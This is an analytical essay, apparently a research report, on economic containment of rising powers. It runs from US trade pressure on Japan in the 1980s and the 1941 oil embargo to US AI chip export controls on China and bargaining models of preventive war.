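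Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that the agreement's price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. Chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience, so selling a new chip cheaply at first can make sense, and a floor based on current costs prevents this. The floor also didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory chips for less than their foreign competitors.

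The market-share target was more successful. Foreign companies had 8.5% of Japan's chip market just before the agreement and 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992. MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and the foreign companies' own sales efforts probably helped, and Japan's weak economy pushed the share past the target. But the target did not restore American leadership. The Heritage Foundation, citing a government advisory committee, puts the Japanese share of world chip sales in 1989 at 51% and the American share at 35%.

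American support for the chip industry at home had mixed results. In 1984 Congress loosened antitrust rules for joint research and banned the copying of chip designs. From 1988 the Defense Department gave $100 million a year for five years to Sematech, a group of American companies working together on manufacturing methods. Another group, U.S. Memories, tried to restart DRAM production but collapsed in 1990 because too few computer makers would invest or promise to buy its chips. American companies did better with products harder to copy, especially Intel's microprocessors. Sales of this kind of chip grew by over 20% a year between 1988 and 1992, compared with about 7% for memory chips.

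Congress also wanted quicker results in other industries. Super 301, a provision passed in 1988, required the government to name the countries and trade barriers it considered most important, negotiate about them, and threaten sanctions if the talks failed. In 1989 the government named Japan over supercomputers, satellites and wood products, and Japan reached agreements on all three the next year. According to Porges, that was also the year a more critical view of the relationship with Japan became mainstream in Washington.

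The Structural Impediments Initiative talks of 1989 to 1990 covered both economies as a whole. American negotiators asked Japan to save less, make it easier to open large shops, and break up close ties between companies. Japan promised 430 trillion yen of public investment over ten years, and the United States promised to reduce its budget deficit. The American demands are hard to describe as containment, because more public investment and lower shop prices would, if anything, have made Japan's economy larger.

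### Keeping technology from an ally

Some American measures were meant to limit Japan's technological progress. An American government worried about *relative gains* might refuse a joint project that would earn the United States $2 billion and Japan $5 billion, because Japan would gain more. Allies usually worry less about this than enemies do, since they don't expect to fight each other.

In October 1986 the Japanese computer company Fujitsu offered to buy Fairchild, a pioneering American chipmaker. Fujitsu withdrew the offer in March 1987 after the secretaries of commerce and defence objected, though people often say that the government blocked the sale. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled company, so foreign ownership alone can't explain the objections. In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio Amendment, which let the president block foreign purchases of American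 companies on national security grounds.

In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. When the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Congress later banned the subsidiary's products for three years and stopped federal agencies from buying most Toshiba goods. The Toshiba affair added to American anger at Japan, but the military worry was about Soviet submarines.

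Japan originally wanted to develop its FS-X fighter aircraft alone. The United States persuaded it to base the design on the American F-16, but a dispute followed when many in Congress objected that Japan would learn too much. *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* (2024) argues that a major fear was that Japanese companies would use the knowledge to build airliners and compete with Boeing. The revised agreement of 1989 came with export controls, which the United States had used mainly against the Soviet bloc. American officials withheld the flight-control software code, and Japanese engineers wrote their own.

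Japan never became a serious rival to Boeing, but the controls probably contributed little to this. Its aircraft industry had already struggled for decades despite generous American help. A small airliner it built in the 1960s failed commercially, and a larger one in the 1970s came to nothing. In 1978, its output of engines and airframes was worth only about 5% of America's.

In 1991, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno compared American responses to Japan in fighters, satellites and high-definition television. He found that concern about relative gains influenced policy on fighters and satellites much more than on television. The White House rejected calls to subsidize American high-definition television, largely because it disliked industrial policy. The American government therefore had no consistent plan to hold Japan back, even at the height of the rivalry.

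### Did the pressure stop Japan's rise?

The timing fits poorly with the claim that US pressure caused Japan's slowdown. Japanese growth had already fallen from about 10% a year in the 1960s to around 4% after the 1973 oil shock. It rose to about 5% in the second half of the 1980s, after the Plaza Accord, and fell to between 1% and 2% only after 1992, more than a decade after the limits on Japanese car exports began. The trade measures covered too few goods to explain such a broad slowdown, so any large effect of US pressure probably came through the yen.

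The argument about the yen is that its rise hurt exporters, so the Bank of Japan cut its main interest rate from 5% to 2.5% between January 1986 and February 1987, then kept it there for over two years. On this view, cheap loans encouraged people to buy shares and land, whose prices tripled or quadrupled between 1985 and 1989. When prices collapsed, borrowers couldn't repay their loans, banks stopped lending freely, and companies spent years paying off debt.

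American policy contributed directly to some of these steps. In October 1986 Baker and the new Japanese finance minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, announced a deal under which Japan would cut its interest rate and increase public spending. In exchange, the United States accepted that the yen had risen enough. The Bank of Japan later concluded that the Ministry of Finance had pushed it into a mistake in the name of international cooperation.

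But Japan chose how long to keep interest rates low. Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, points out that by 1987 the strong yen was clearly not causing a slump, so there was little need to keep rates so low for two more years. It also doubts that low interest rates are a major cause of bubbles. The Japan Times (2025) says the mainstream view in Tokyo blames Japanese officials' response more than the accord itself.

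A strong currency and American pressure weren't enough to cause a bubble in land and shares, since West Germany faced both and had no bubble comparable to Japan's. By Ito's figures, the yen and the mark both rose by about 50% against the dollar between the first trading day after the Plaza meeting and the Louvre meeting. The United States also pressed both countries to stimulate their economies.

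A rival account by Ronald McKinnon and Kenichi Ohno relies less on the bubble. They argue that trade disputes kept pushing the yen up, which lowered Japanese prices and led to stagnation, and that the weak economy then bought fewer imports, which caused more disputes. This probably explains Japan's troubles in the early 1990s partly. *Time of Troubles*, a paper on the yen and Japan's economy from 1985 to 2008, identifies two recessions that a strong yen caused, one of them in that period. But the economy got worse between 1995 and 1998, even though the yen fell from 81 to the dollar to almost 150.

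The banking system better explains those years. Banks hid their losses instead of writing off bad loans, and the government was slow to force write-offs. Small lenders began to fail in 1995, and a large bank and one of the four biggest stockbrokers failed in November 1997. The authorities did not bring the crisis under control until 2003. This helps explain why a fall in asset prices did so much lasting damage.

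Two other causes would have slowed Japan even without a bubble. Output per head was about 85% of the American level by 1991, so Japanese companies had fewer foreign methods left to copy. *Japan's Lost Decades Began in 1985* argues that export-led growth was reaching its limits by the mid-1980s. Japan's population was also ageing. The number of people aged 15 to 64 fell from about 87 million in 1995 to 74 million in 2024, while in the United States it rose by about a quarter.

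At purchasing power parity, Japan's economy was about 38% as large as America's in 1995 and 22% as large in 2024. By a rough calculation, if output per person of working age had grown equally fast in both countries, changes in the working-age population alone would have reduced the ratio to about 26%. Demographic change, which American trade policy did not cause, therefore accounts for most of Japan's relative decline since 1995 on this measure.

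American pressure may have done more lasting harm to Japan's chip industry, but even there the evidence is mixed. The agreement's price floors helped Samsung and other Korean companies, which later took much of the memory market from Japan. Those companies would probably have entered the market anyway, though perhaps later. In the meantime, the agreement made Japanese producers richer.

### Why the dispute stayed peaceful

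Japan's economy was catching up, but its chance of winning a war against the United States hardly changed. It spent only about 1% of GDP on defence, had no nuclear weapons and relied for protection on the United States, which kept around 50,000 troops there. American leaders had no reason to fear that Japan would later back harsher demands with the threat of war, so they had no motive for a preventive attack.

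Japan had good reasons not to escalate either. More than a third of its exports went to the United States in the mid-1980s, so losing the American market would have cost it far more than limiting car sales there. It also needed American protection from the Soviet Union. The restrictions often compensated Japanese carmakers and chipmakers by letting them charge more for what they still sold.

The alliance also restrained the United States. In the early 1980s, the State Department and the National Security Council wouldn't let trade negotiators even hint at retaliation over chips, according to an American official whom Irwin quotes. Part of the Pentagon wanted to keep buying cheap Japanese components and stay on good terms with an important ally. This restraint weakened as the Soviet threat faded. In 1989 the Defense Department wrote that the greatest challenge to America's technology and industrial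 base would come from its own allies. The alliance and most of the trade still survived.

"Peaceful containment" describes only part of this history. The limits on car exports, the objections to Fujitsu and the controls on the FS-X were meant to restrict Japanese companies or their access to technology. The Plaza Accord was meant to correct an overvalued dollar, and much of the other pressure was meant to help American companies sell more in Japan. The dispute was peaceful, but it is weak evidence that a dominant state can hold back a rival by economic means.

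Much of the pressure also relied on Japanese cooperation. MITI enforced the price floors and pressed companies to buy foreign chips, and Japan's finance minister offered to strengthen the yen. An adversary would be much less likely to help and would have more reason to treat a restriction as preparation for war, as Japan's leaders did when the United States cut off its oil in 1941. China today depends on foreign markets, as Japan did, but it has its own nuclear weapons and hosts no American troops, so the United States has less leverage over it and more to fear from its growth.

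Trade pressure worked slowly, even on a cooperative ally. American chip executives began making regular trips to Washington in the autumn of 1981. They got an agreement almost five years later and reached the market share they sought in Japan after eleven. In eleven years, a leader growing at 30% a year would become 13 times as large relative to rivals growing at 3%. Those rivals would also lack the United States' two main sources of leverage over Japan, because none of them would be the leader's protector or be able to offer it a market as large as its own.

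## Embargoes and export controls against a rival

An embargo can slow a rival by making it do without the embargoed goods, produce them at greater cost or buy them from smugglers. It can also convince the rival's leaders that their country will only get weaker, which gives them a reason to fight while they still can. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, less than five months after losing access to American oil, though it tolerated American trade pressure in the 1980s.

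### Why losing trade can lead to war

Liberal scholars argue that trade keeps the peace because it gives states more to lose from war, while realists argue that it makes states vulnerable and tempts them to seize what they need. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay by Jack Snyder, notes considerable evidence for both views. In his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War*, Copeland tried to reconcile them by also considering a state's expectations about future trade, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book. A state has good reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to stay open, but more reason to start a crisis if it expects to lose its markets and raw materials.

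Suppose a state gains 10 a year from trade but would lose 30 if it were cut off. If the state sees a 90% chance that trade will continue, the expected value of trade is 6. If that chance falls to 60%, the expected value is −6, even though no one has imposed an embargo yet. At the same 60%, a state that would lose only 5 from a cut-off would still value the trade at 4. Dependence therefore makes a government much more sensitive to hints of an embargo.

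Monteiro and Debs object that Copeland doesn't explain where these expectations come from. Without an independent measure of them, a historian could treat the fact that leaders fought as evidence that they had expected to lose trade. Monteiro and Debs's own model starts from a dominant state's control over the resources and markets a weaker state needs. This creates another commitment problem, because the dominant state can't commit to leaving the weaker state alone once the weaker state has invested.

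In each round, the weaker state invests, and the dominant state then proposes how to divide the output. The weaker state ends up with roughly what it could get by fighting. If it expects to keep only a fifth of what it produces, it invests very little, and both states lose the output it could have produced. A war is expensive, but the winner keeps everything afterwards and invests fully. In the two-round version with fixed military strength, war occurs when:

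d × L > (1 + d) × c

Here L is the net output lost to low investment in the second round, c is the two states' combined cost of war per round, and d is the discount factor. For example, suppose an investment of I produces output of 20√I, and d = 0.9. A state that kept all its output would invest 100 and produce 200, for a net gain of 100.

| Weaker state's chance of winning in the second round | Investment in peace | Net output lost | War occurs if it costs less than |
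|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 64 | 30 per round |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 12 per round |
| 0.8 | 64 | 4 | 2 per round |

In this model, the weakest state has the most reason to fight, the opposite of Fearon's result that a state far behind its rival won't attack. The results differ because the prize has a fixed size in Fearon's model but depends on investment in this one. A growing lead should make the leader safer from attack, but if the leader also uses that lead to restrict its rivals' growth, some of them might decide that even a war they would probably lose is better than the peace they have.

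The model probably overstates this danger because it assumes that a victory would completely remove the dominant state's economic power, which a much weaker state can rarely hope to do. Monteiro and Debs also identify conditions that make war less likely, such as when the weaker state has its own resources and markets, or when trade rules discourage singling out one country.

### The oil embargo of 1941

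After Japan invaded China in 1937, the United States at first only asked its companies not to sell Japan certain goods. It ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940, and that July Congress let President Franklin Roosevelt require licences for exports useful in war. He soon restricted aviation fuel and the best scrap iron. After Japanese troops entered northern Indochina in September, he banned the sale of all scrap iron and steel to Japan. Japan was buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, but Roosevelt did not restrict ordinary oil, largely because he feared that a cut-off would push Japan into seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

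In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Formally, the order only required a licence for each transaction, but officials refused to release the money for any oil, so within weeks the freeze had become a total cut-off. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended that. Monteiro and Debs instead describe a complete oil embargo starting the day after the freeze. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also froze Japanese assets, which closed off the main alternative suppliers.

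Japan's leaders could now calculate when their oil would run out. At the end of July, the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that stocks would last about two years, or 18 months in a war. On 5 November Teiichi Suzuki, head of the Cabinet Planning Board, presented a forecast for a war in which Japan captured the Dutch oilfields. The figures are in millions of kilolitres.

| Year of war | Stock at start | New supply | Consumption | Stock at end |
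|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.4 | 0.85 | 5.2 | 4.05 |
| Second | 4.05 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 1.65 |
| Third | 1.65 | 5.3 | 4.75 | 2.2 |

Suzuki thought Japan needed a minimum reserve of 1.5 million kilolitres, so even with captured oil it would nearly run short in the second year. Without captured oil, the stock would run out before that year ended. Every month of negotiation also used fuel that the navy would need if the talks failed. Nagano complained in October that his ships were burning 400 tonnes an hour.

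Japan had other reasons to fight soon. The United States had begun a programme to enlarge its navy by about 70%, and Japanese commanders wanted to finish their landings before the weather got worse. A winter campaign would also make a Soviet attack in the north less likely. In September the Japanese government decided it would choose war if diplomacy had failed by early October, and it later moved the deadline to the end of November.

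The embargo clearly affected the timing of the war, but whether it caused the war is harder to say. Japan's leaders had decided on 2 July, before the freeze, to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. American officials were trying to stop Japan's conquests and feared that it would attack the Soviet Union, so they were not simply trying to keep a competitor poor. Without the embargo, Japan might still have gone to war, but it would have had less reason to do so in December 1941.

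Both governments tried to negotiate a settlement. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States sold it oil again. The United States responded by asking Japan to leave all of Indochina and China. Neither side had much reason to trust a smaller deal, since the United States could cut off the oil again once the troops had left, and Japan could use the oil to prepare its next advance.

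Monteiro and Debs call Japan a rising state because its economy grew from 15% of the size of America's in 1929 to 23% in 1940. Japan's economy grew almost 4% a year faster than America's, but that period includes the American Depression. By 1941 Japan was about to lose its main source of fuel, so Copeland's emphasis on what leaders expected fits the case better than past growth does.

### The technology embargo on the Soviet bloc

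The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc without provoking a war. From 1950 to 1994, they coordinated through a committee known as CoCom. Its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and any member could veto an exception. The United States initially wanted a broad embargo, but Western European governments, which had more trade to lose, secured much shorter lists in 1954.

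The controls probably delayed particular technologies more than they slowed Soviet growth. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and its versions appeared about seven or eight years after the originals, partly because of poor quality control in Soviet factories. The Soviet economy grew fastest in the 1950s, when the controls were strictest, and slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, after trade with the West had increased. This suggests that the embargo was not a major reason for the slowdown.

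The allies also disagreed whenever the controls became expensive. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but their governments told them to honour their contracts, and he gave up within five months. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that export controls had cost the American economy about $9 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Smuggling and spying weakened the controls further, as the sale of Toshiba's machine tools to the Soviet Union showed.

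Monteiro and Debs attribute the absence of war to the two blocs' separate markets and resources, the low trade between them, and nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had plenty of oil and metals, and its leaders had never expected much trade with the West. Unlike Japan, it was not running out of a vital reserve, so it did not have to decide by a certain date whether to fight. The embargo also acted slowly, and a seven-year lag matters much less at ordinary growth rates than it would if the leader grew at 30% a year.

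### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and restricted the equipment for making them. A year later it tightened the limits because Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below them. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, reports that Japan and the Netherlands also restricted equipment sales and that ASML has withheld its best machines. In January 2025 President Joe Biden's administration extended the licence requirement for chips to the whole world, but in May Donald Trump's administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the new rule.

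Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful but older chip, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000. But few of these chips seem to have reached China. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, a Commerce official said in July that shipments had started but were very small, and Nvidia has since stopped them.

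The United States tightened its export controls again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia. A new rule requires a licence for any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. Data centres with Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers. The American Action Forum, a think tank, adds that the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026.

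The new rule could soon have a noticeable effect. Chips rented abroad supply about 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips about 22%, according to Institute for Progress estimates in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Losing all the rented capacity would set China back about five months if its total computing power otherwise doubled every year. Losing the smuggled chips as well would increase the setback to 11 months, but chips already in China will keep working. Enforcement will also be difficult. The United States had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 and planned to have 20 by the end of 2026.

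Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing power.

Even with these leaks, the controls have probably kept China's computing power well below what its companies would have bought. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Some of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies have more money to spend. But requests for 3.4 million chips in six months suggest that Chinese companies have enough customers to use more chips than they can get.

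China can't yet make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

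An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the 879,000 approved chips would have given China roughly as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 production. In the short run, licensing decisions can matter as much to China's supply of computing power as its whole domestic chip industry does.

### Substitution

Restrictions also encourage a rival to replace what it can't buy. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that by October 2025 some Chinese developers had begun to run and even train their models on Chinese chips. It links this shift to the export controls, but the timing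 alone doesn't prove that they caused it. The Chinese government had also made chips a top priority for many years, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

Chinese companies have also learned to do more with less computing power. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China was concentrating on efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in the physical world, partly because chips and capital were scarce. This helps explain why its best models trail American ones by only about six months. So far, the controls have limited the amount of AI China can run much more than the quality of its models. If economic growth comes to depend on running AI at very large scale, the chip shortage will matter more than the six-month lag suggests.

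The controls also harm the United States. The think tank ITIF (2025) estimates from a model that if the American chip industry stopped selling to China completely, foreign competitors would gain about $76 billion of its sales in the first year, with only $9 billion of that going to Chinese companies. American chip companies would also cut research spending by about 24%, which could slow the technological progress that the controls are meant to protect.

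### What China can withhold

China's strongest countermeasure is its control of minerals. In 2024 it mined 60% and refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Cars, wind turbines, missiles and many robots need these magnets. In December 2024, after new American chip restrictions, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, it required export licences for seven rare earths.

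China's export controls on rare earths quickly affected factories. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it was short of magnets. That October, China announced much wider controls, which also covered some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. The two governments then agreed to a truce in which China suspended the October measures for a year and the United States suspended a new rule extending its export blacklist to companies' subsidiaries. China had forced a stronger economy to suspend an export control within about a month, although China was also under pressure from American tariffs.

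The truce was still in force in early December 2026, but China had suspended the October measures only until 10 January 2027 and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony only until 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Its general licence requirements and its ban on sales to the American military remained in force. By Copeland's reasoning, two-month extensions do little to reassure either country, because they give both reason to expect another cut-off and prepare for it.

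Reducing dependence on a rival's exports takes years. China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Japan then invested in an Australian producer and built up stocks. More than a decade later, Japan still bought over half of its rare earths from China. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a chapter from a congressional commission's report, warns that the United States may also become dependent on China in other areas, with circuit boards a concern now and simpler kinds of chips later.

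### Who could slow whom

If the United States grew far ahead of other economies, other countries could try to withhold the inputs it needed. This table gives rough estimates of how quickly that would take effect.

| Input | Main supplier | When shortages would begin | Time to replace most of the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | China | 1 to 2 months | 3 to 10 years |
| Production of advanced chips | Taiwan | Weeks for new chips | 3 to 5 years |
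| Advanced lithography machines | Netherlands | A year or more | Over 10 years |
| Oil and gas | Gulf states | Prices rise at once | Little to replace |

Foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, are probably the most important of these. In 2022, Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for the most complex logic chips and the United States had none, according to ITIF (2025). TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, but most production is still in Taiwan. If it were interrupted, the United States could not add chips quickly, though the chips it already has would still work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* quotes an Epoch estimate that the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s. If 72% of them are in the United States, China would need about 16 years to match the US total at Huawei's 2026 rate of production.

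An interruption to Taiwan's chip supply would hurt China too. Epoch estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as America's. Taiwan depends on American protection, so its government is unlikely to join an embargo against the United States. The Dutch are in a similar position, and existing lithography machines would keep working for years if engineers continued to service them. Energy offers rivals even less leverage, because the United States produces more than it uses. China imports most of its oil, so it would be much more vulnerable to an energy embargo if it became the leader.

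These embargoes would delay a fast-growing leader more than stop it. If shortages halved a leader's growth from 30% to 15% a year for two years, its economy would end up 22% smaller than it would otherwise have been. It could make up that loss in about 11 months at its old growth rate. The delay might give an existing alliance time to respond, but France and Russia took three and a half years to form theirs.

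The leader's own restrictions would be more useful for keeping an existing lead. American controls have left China with a chip shortage that could last until at least 2030. But four years of controls have not stopped China from following closely behind American AI models, and the United States needed help from Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers to make the controls work.

The chip controls have so far shown little sign of bringing China close to war. Monteiro and Debs thought in 2018 that nuclear weapons and the World Trade Organization would keep the economic relationship peaceful. The trade rules look much weaker now, but nuclear weapons still make war extremely destructive, and China can still buy most of what it needs. Chips, unlike oil, also aren't used up by use, so a country that can't buy new ones falls further behind each year but has no fixed date by which it must fight.

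If AI made growth much faster and computing power became necessary for almost everything an economy produces, Chinese leaders might come to see a chip embargo as a permanent limit on their country's growth, much as Japan's leaders saw the loss of oil. The factories that make most of the best chips are also about 180 kilometres from China's coast. China would gain less from capturing them than Japan hoped to gain from the Dutch oilfields, because the factories couldn't run for long without foreign machines, parts and materials. But China could still stop them from supplying the United States.

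## Errors in judging a rival's growth

In 1941 Japan's planners could measure their own oil stocks, but governments usually have to guess how strong a rival will be in five or ten years. If they overestimate its growth, they may attack a state that was never going to threaten them, or waste money on weapons. If they underestimate it, they may respond too late, or even start a war they will lose because the rival looks easy to defeat.

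The bargaining model shows roughly how sure a government must be of its rival's growth before it attacks. Suppose a declining state has an even chance of winning a war today, and its rival's chance might later rise from 50% to 90% or might stay the same. With Fearon's numbers, the declining state attacks if it thinks the probability of that rise is above about 17%. In Powell's version, the threshold is about 45%. A government that wrongly put the probability at 50% would therefore attack in both versions, even if the true probability was only 10% and it would have done better to wait.

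*Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a model of war in which states estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and keep revising their estimates. War is still possible, but less common than in models where states know in advance how power will shift. This is reassuring if governments allow for their own errors, but they have often failed to do so.

### Secret weapons and open growth

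Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, separate shifts in power that a state chooses, by investing in weapons, from shifts that come from general economic growth. They argue that if a rival can see a weapons programme and would rather attack than let it succeed, the government considering the programme expects an attack and doesn't start it, so the threat keeps the peace without being carried out.

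If the rival might not notice, the government may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it once it's too late to stop. The rival knows this, so it may attack on incomplete evidence, and may attack a state that has no weapons programme.

In a simplified example, a state can spend 12 to build a weapon that would gain it 20 at its rival's expense. The rival would lose 5 by attacking, but an attack always stops the programme. If the rival can see everything, it attacks any programme, since losing 5 is better than losing 20, so the state never starts one.

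If the rival can't see whether the state is building the weapon, the only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable. The rival would never attack a state that never built the weapon, so that state would gain by building it. If the state always built it, the rival would always attack, and the state would do better not to build. In the stable outcome, the state builds the weapon 25% of the time, which makes the rival indifferent between attacking and waiting (5 = 0.25 × 20). The rival attacks 40% of the time, which makes the state indifferent about building (0.6 × 20 = 12). Three out of four attacks therefore hit a state that isn't building the weapon. That share would rise to nine out of ten if the rival lost only 2 by attacking instead of 5.

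In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, a post announcing the article, Monteiro writes that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. The article's example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein had left it unclear whether Iraq had disarmed, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still be dangerous.

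The example only partly fits the theory. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002, and two weeks before the invasion the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. A government that mainly wanted to resolve its doubts could have given the inspectors a few more months. Uncertainty made the war easier to justify, but President George W. Bush's administration probably had other reasons for it.

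Economic growth differs from military investment because a rival can rarely deter it. Growth makes a country's people richer whatever its military value, and no government would hold its economy back for long to calm a rival. Debs and Monteiro accept the usual view that a large and rapid shift in power from growth is enough to cause a preventive war, even if both sides have full information. They think growth rarely causes such shifts, and that most come from military investment.

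AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. A data centre is an investment that a rival can see and threaten, perhaps with sabotage. But most of its work is commercial, so a leader that gave in to the threat would lose economic growth as well as a possible weapon. Stopping a leader from building data centres would therefore take a much stronger threat than stopping an ordinary arms programme.

### German estimates of Russia before 1914

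German leaders before the First World War thought Russia was weak but feared how strong it would become. Wohlforth's *The Perception of Power* (1987) traces these views through diplomatic records, and Roads to the Great War's *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (2021) reprints a long extract. Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1905, and in the Balkan crises of 1908–09 and 1912 German officials considered it too weak to act. In October 1913 the Kaiser said he need not worry about Russia for another six years.

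The mood among German generals worsened as Russia's economy grew and the country adopted a four-year rearmament plan. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. He saw no alternative to fighting a preventive war while Germany could still come out of it fairly well. According to Schools History's *Van Evera on beliefs about threats to German independence (pre-1914)*, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wondered whether to bother planting trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years.

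In the bargaining model, the most dangerous combination of beliefs is a low estimate of a rival's present strength and a high estimate of its future strength. The first makes an attack look promising, and the second makes waiting look worse.

Moltke may have been right about the dates. Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, later said that even with French support Russia would have been clearly inferior to Germany and Austria until 1917 or 1918. The Germans were more clearly wrong about Russia's strength in 1914. Russian armies invaded East Prussia less than three weeks after the war began, sooner than German planners had expected, although Germany soon defeated them there. Nobody can know whether Russia, once it had finished arming, would have attacked Germany.

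Historians also disagree about how much these fears mattered. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg has criticized Fritz Fischer's thesis that Germany was driven to fight before Russian rearmament peaked in 1917. Copeland, whose theory depends on such fears, found Trachtenberg's essay interesting but flawed.

In *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, Tessman, Peltier and Higgins offer a psychological explanation for the sudden change in German views. They argue that leaders adjust their estimate of a rival too little each year, until a shock such as a war forces them to replace it. Russia's defeat in 1905 led German leaders to dismiss its power, so its later recovery alarmed them more. They adjusted data on national capabilities to reflect these habits, then compared the results with German diplomatic documents from 1871 to 1914. The adjusted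 scores matched German opinion better than the raw ones. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one country, and researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing how to make such adjustments.

If leaders act on perceived power, some of the statistical evidence on power and war is weaker than it looks. Wohlforth gives the example of a well-known study that found power was spread evenly among states before the big wars of the twentieth century. The study assigned Russia 18% of world power before 1914. Lowering Russia's share to 10% and giving Germany the difference would be closer to what people believed at the time. This change would raise the study's index of power concentration from 0.208, near the lowest value in the data, to 0.244, near the average of 0.250. The First World War would then no longer count as a case of evenly spread power.

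### From the Luftwaffe to Japan

Wark (2010), in *The Ultimate Enemy*, found that British intelligence badly underestimated German rearmament at first and then, within a few years, wildly overestimated it. The Air Ministry's worst case was a massive bombing campaign that would break civilian morale and force a quick surrender. In 1937 British planners thought such a campaign might kill 600,000 people in two months. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians during the whole Second World War. In September 1938, the German general in charge of planning an air war against Britain reported that he didn't have the means to win one.

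Even historians have found the German air force hard to count. Churchill's biographer Martin Gilbert wrote that it had at least 4,300 front-line aircraft in September 1939. Overy (1984), in *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939*, puts the true figure at 2,893 serviceable combat aircraft.

The early underestimates gave Britain less reason to rearm, and the later overestimates made concessions to Hitler look wiser. History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* calls simple fear of bombing an important element in appeasement. But according to Wark, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain used intelligence to support what he already believed and ignored the rest, so better estimates might have changed his policy less than one would hope. By 1939 British officials had decided, largely on faith, that they would win.

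The table lists some later errors.

| Case | Estimate | Later finding | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet army, 1941 | About 200 divisions | Germany had counted 360 by August | Germany invaded, expecting a short campaign |
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most likely in 1953 | Tested in August 1949 | The United States put off rearming |
| "Bomber gap", 1956 | Up to 800 Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960 | Fewer than 200 | Congress added over $900 million to the air force's budget |
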